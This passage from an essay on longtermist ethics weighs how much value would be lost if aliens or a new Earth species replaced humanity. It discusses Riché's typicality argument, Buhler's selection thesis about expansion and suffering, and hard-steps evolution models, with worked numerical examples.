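He then argues that these civilisations differ less than people think. A species that spreads through space probably evolved on a certain kind of planet, has a big brain, lives socially, and built a productive economy before its rivals did. Competition at each stage eliminates some species, so the successful ones should resemble one another more than a random sample of intelligent creatures would. Riché also thinks we know too little about the next billion years to predict confidently how the remaining differences would affect value. He guesses that others would do 95–99% as much good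 per unit as humans, but uses 90% to be cautious. He thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 25% and 200%.

Humanity can be typical and still be hard to replace. If each of 100 species valued its own future at 1 and any other species' future at 0.01, an outsider who averaged their opinions would rank all the futures equally. But each species would still lose 99% of what it cares about if another took its place.

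Humanity isn't a random draw by our own standards, then, because those standards came from humans. Riché recognises this, and says that his hypothesis fails if we care only about our precise values, aliens' values are much more varied than ours, and humans succeed in acting on their values. He offers his conclusion to people who are impartial. If moral realism is false, he takes impartiality to mean treating humans and aliens symmetrically, so that if you value something only because humans value it, you should also value what aliens value because they value it.

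That is only one way to be impartial. As with the pebble-sorters, you can give everyone's welfare equal weight without promoting everyone's goals. Soares, who considers himself cosmopolitan, says that cosmopolitanism doesn't mean averaging everyone's goals. On his kind of impartiality, we have to find out what the aliens would do before we can say that their future is as good as ours.

Riché's argument is stronger if there is a moral truth. A commenter on Tabarrok's post argued that if value is discoverable, like mathematics, aliens are as likely to discover it as we are. Another replied that even a 20% chance that our ethics is unique to humans is enough to favour a human future, unless aliens have some offsetting advantage.

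This reply gives a reason to prefer the human future, but perhaps only a modest one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that aliens would do as much good as we would and a 20% chance that they would do only 0.01 as much. On average, they would do 0.802 as much good, so replacing us would lose about a fifth of the value, even if they used all the resources. If the probabilities are reversed, the average falls to about 0.21, which is still far above 0.01. Even a moderate chance that aliens would do well raises the average a lot, so a person has to be confident that they would do badly to expect almost nothing from them.

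It also seems fair to assume that humans are typical in some ways that our values don't determine. For example, humans may be no better than other species at living up to their ideals or at keeping power away from cruel leaders. Failings like these would narrow the gap in value between our future and theirs.

### Does expansion reward indifference?

The civilisations that end up with most of the universe may not be typical. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Buhler argues that some values make a species expand faster than others do, so these values should be more common among the species that control the most space. For instance, a species that dislikes polluting other planets would probably spread more slowly than one that values spreading for its own sake.

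Buhler applies this to suffering. Suppose two groups both want to fill space with happy lives, but only one also wants to avoid causing suffering. That group takes time to check that its machines don't feel pain, that its settlements won't become cruel, and that its plans won't provoke a war. The other group sets off at once and, if they are competing for the same galaxies, gets more of them. The largest civilisations might therefore want happiness much as we do but not mind how much misery they cause in pursuing it.

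The strength of this effect depends on where the competition takes place. If two species start at the same time in different parts of the universe, and one travels 10% more slowly because it is careful, the careful species has only a mild disadvantage. The volume each reaches grows with the cube of its speed, so the careful species reaches about 73% as much space as the other. A commenter on Buhler's post added that if good engines let everyone travel at nearly the speed of light, even a species with little interest in expanding would spread almost as fast as one obsessed with it.

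Competition within a single species could be much harsher, because small differences compound. Suppose careful settlers establish 1% fewer new colonies than careless ones at every stage of expansion. If both groups start out equal in number, the careless colonies outnumber the careful ones by about 23,000 to one after 1,000 stages. Hanson suggested in 1998 that colonists at the front of such an expansion would come to value mainly whatever kept them there.

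The obvious reply is to expand first and pursue other values later. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, argued in 2012 that with this strategy, beings who wanted to create rich and happy lives could compete almost as well as beings who cared only about expansion. The strategy works well for creating happiness, which can be postponed. Buhler thinks it works less well for preventing suffering. If the expansion itself causes suffering, or starts a war, nobody can prevent that afterwards.

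Another commenter thought that selection would be extremely weak between civilisations and fairly weak within them, because strong selection needs many different groups competing for a long time. A government that fixed its society's basic values before expansion began could prevent most of this selection. Buhler agrees that such a lock-in would leave only competition between civilisations. He calls the basic thesis trivially true but is very unsure how much it matters.

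If selection has a strong effect, it would affect humans too, because a humanity that spread through millions of galaxies would face the same pressures as any alien species. As we spread, we might lose the concern for strangers that we hope to bring to the universe. Selection would then make the alien future worse, but it would also narrow the gap between that future and ours.

In 2018, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued that, whether or not it is good for humans to settle space, it would probably be worse if someone else did. They expected our values after reflection to be closer to those of our descendants than to those of aliens or another species from Earth, so they counted the prospect of being replaced as a reason to prevent human extinction. Buhler thinks this argument may hold for civilisations that stay small, but that it fails for the largest ones if they are sentient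 and we judge them impartially. He concedes that human descendants might still be somewhat more likely than aliens to create pleasure.

In a 2021 critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case, Anthony DiGiovanni rejected their confidence that preventing extinction does good on balance. The disagreement is partly about how much weight suffering deserves and partly about what humans would do. Riché collected arguments on both sides. Humans seem unusually compassionate for an animal, which suggests that other intelligent species might care less about their victims. On the other hand, a sentient species that cares about feelings is more likely to create beings who can suffer, and an enemy who wanted to hurt it would know to threaten suffering.

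This debate doesn't establish whether aliens would do 90% as much good as humans or only 1%. But listing the ways aliens might be worse isn't enough to defend a low figure, because a human future that expanded as far as theirs might go wrong in many of the same ways.

### Would Earth produce another intelligent species?

Our replacements might evolve on Earth, though most of this discussion assumes they would come from other galaxies. Hanson's team estimates that Earth will stay habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, which is about twice as long as the time since humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor.

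Much depends on whether the last stages of human evolution were hard. If the hard steps came early, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, every animal that survived us would already have passed them. If the step from clever animal to civilisation was itself hard, it may never happen again. Suppose this step has the same chance of happening each year and takes an average of *a* years. The chance that it happens within 1.1 billion years is nearly 100% if *a* is 100 million, 67% if it is a billion, and 10% if it is ten billion. We can't infer *a* from our own case, because the step must have happened at least once for anyone to ask.

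Mills and his colleagues' alternative to the hard-steps model supports the optimistic end of this range. They think the evolution of creatures comparable to humans was more predictable than the hard-steps model implies, although they don't claim that *Homo sapiens* itself was inevitable. A commenter on Tabarrok's post was more pessimistic. He pointed out that human extinction would be some evidence that intelligent species tend to die out, and he thought many things had to go right for humans to become as cooperative as they are.

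A new species from Earth would have two advantages over aliens as a successor. It would descend from animals that can probably already feel, so it would be more likely to have a welfare. It would also start from Earth, as we did. If it appeared within 50 million years, it could claim most of the galaxies we would have claimed before the aliens in Hanson's model arrived, so the delay might reduce the future's value relatively little.

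As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is an even chance that such a species arises on Earth, and that it would get nearly all of our resources and do 30% as much good with them as we would. If it doesn't arise, aliens get 84% of those resources and do 10% as much good with them. The average share of value kept is then half of 30% plus half of 8.4%, or about 19%. The species from Earth contributes 15 of those 19 percentage points, even though discussions of who might replace us usually start with aliens.

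In this example, the loss depends heavily on what causes our extinction. A virus that killed only humans would leave the apes, crows and octopuses alive, and about 81% of the long-run value would be lost. A disaster that killed every animal on Earth would leave only the aliens, and the loss would rise to about 92%. As Riché points out, replacing humans with something that expanded and did nothing good would be worse still. A paperclip maximiser that spread from Earth would prevent any successor from arising here and take galaxies that aliens could have put to better use.
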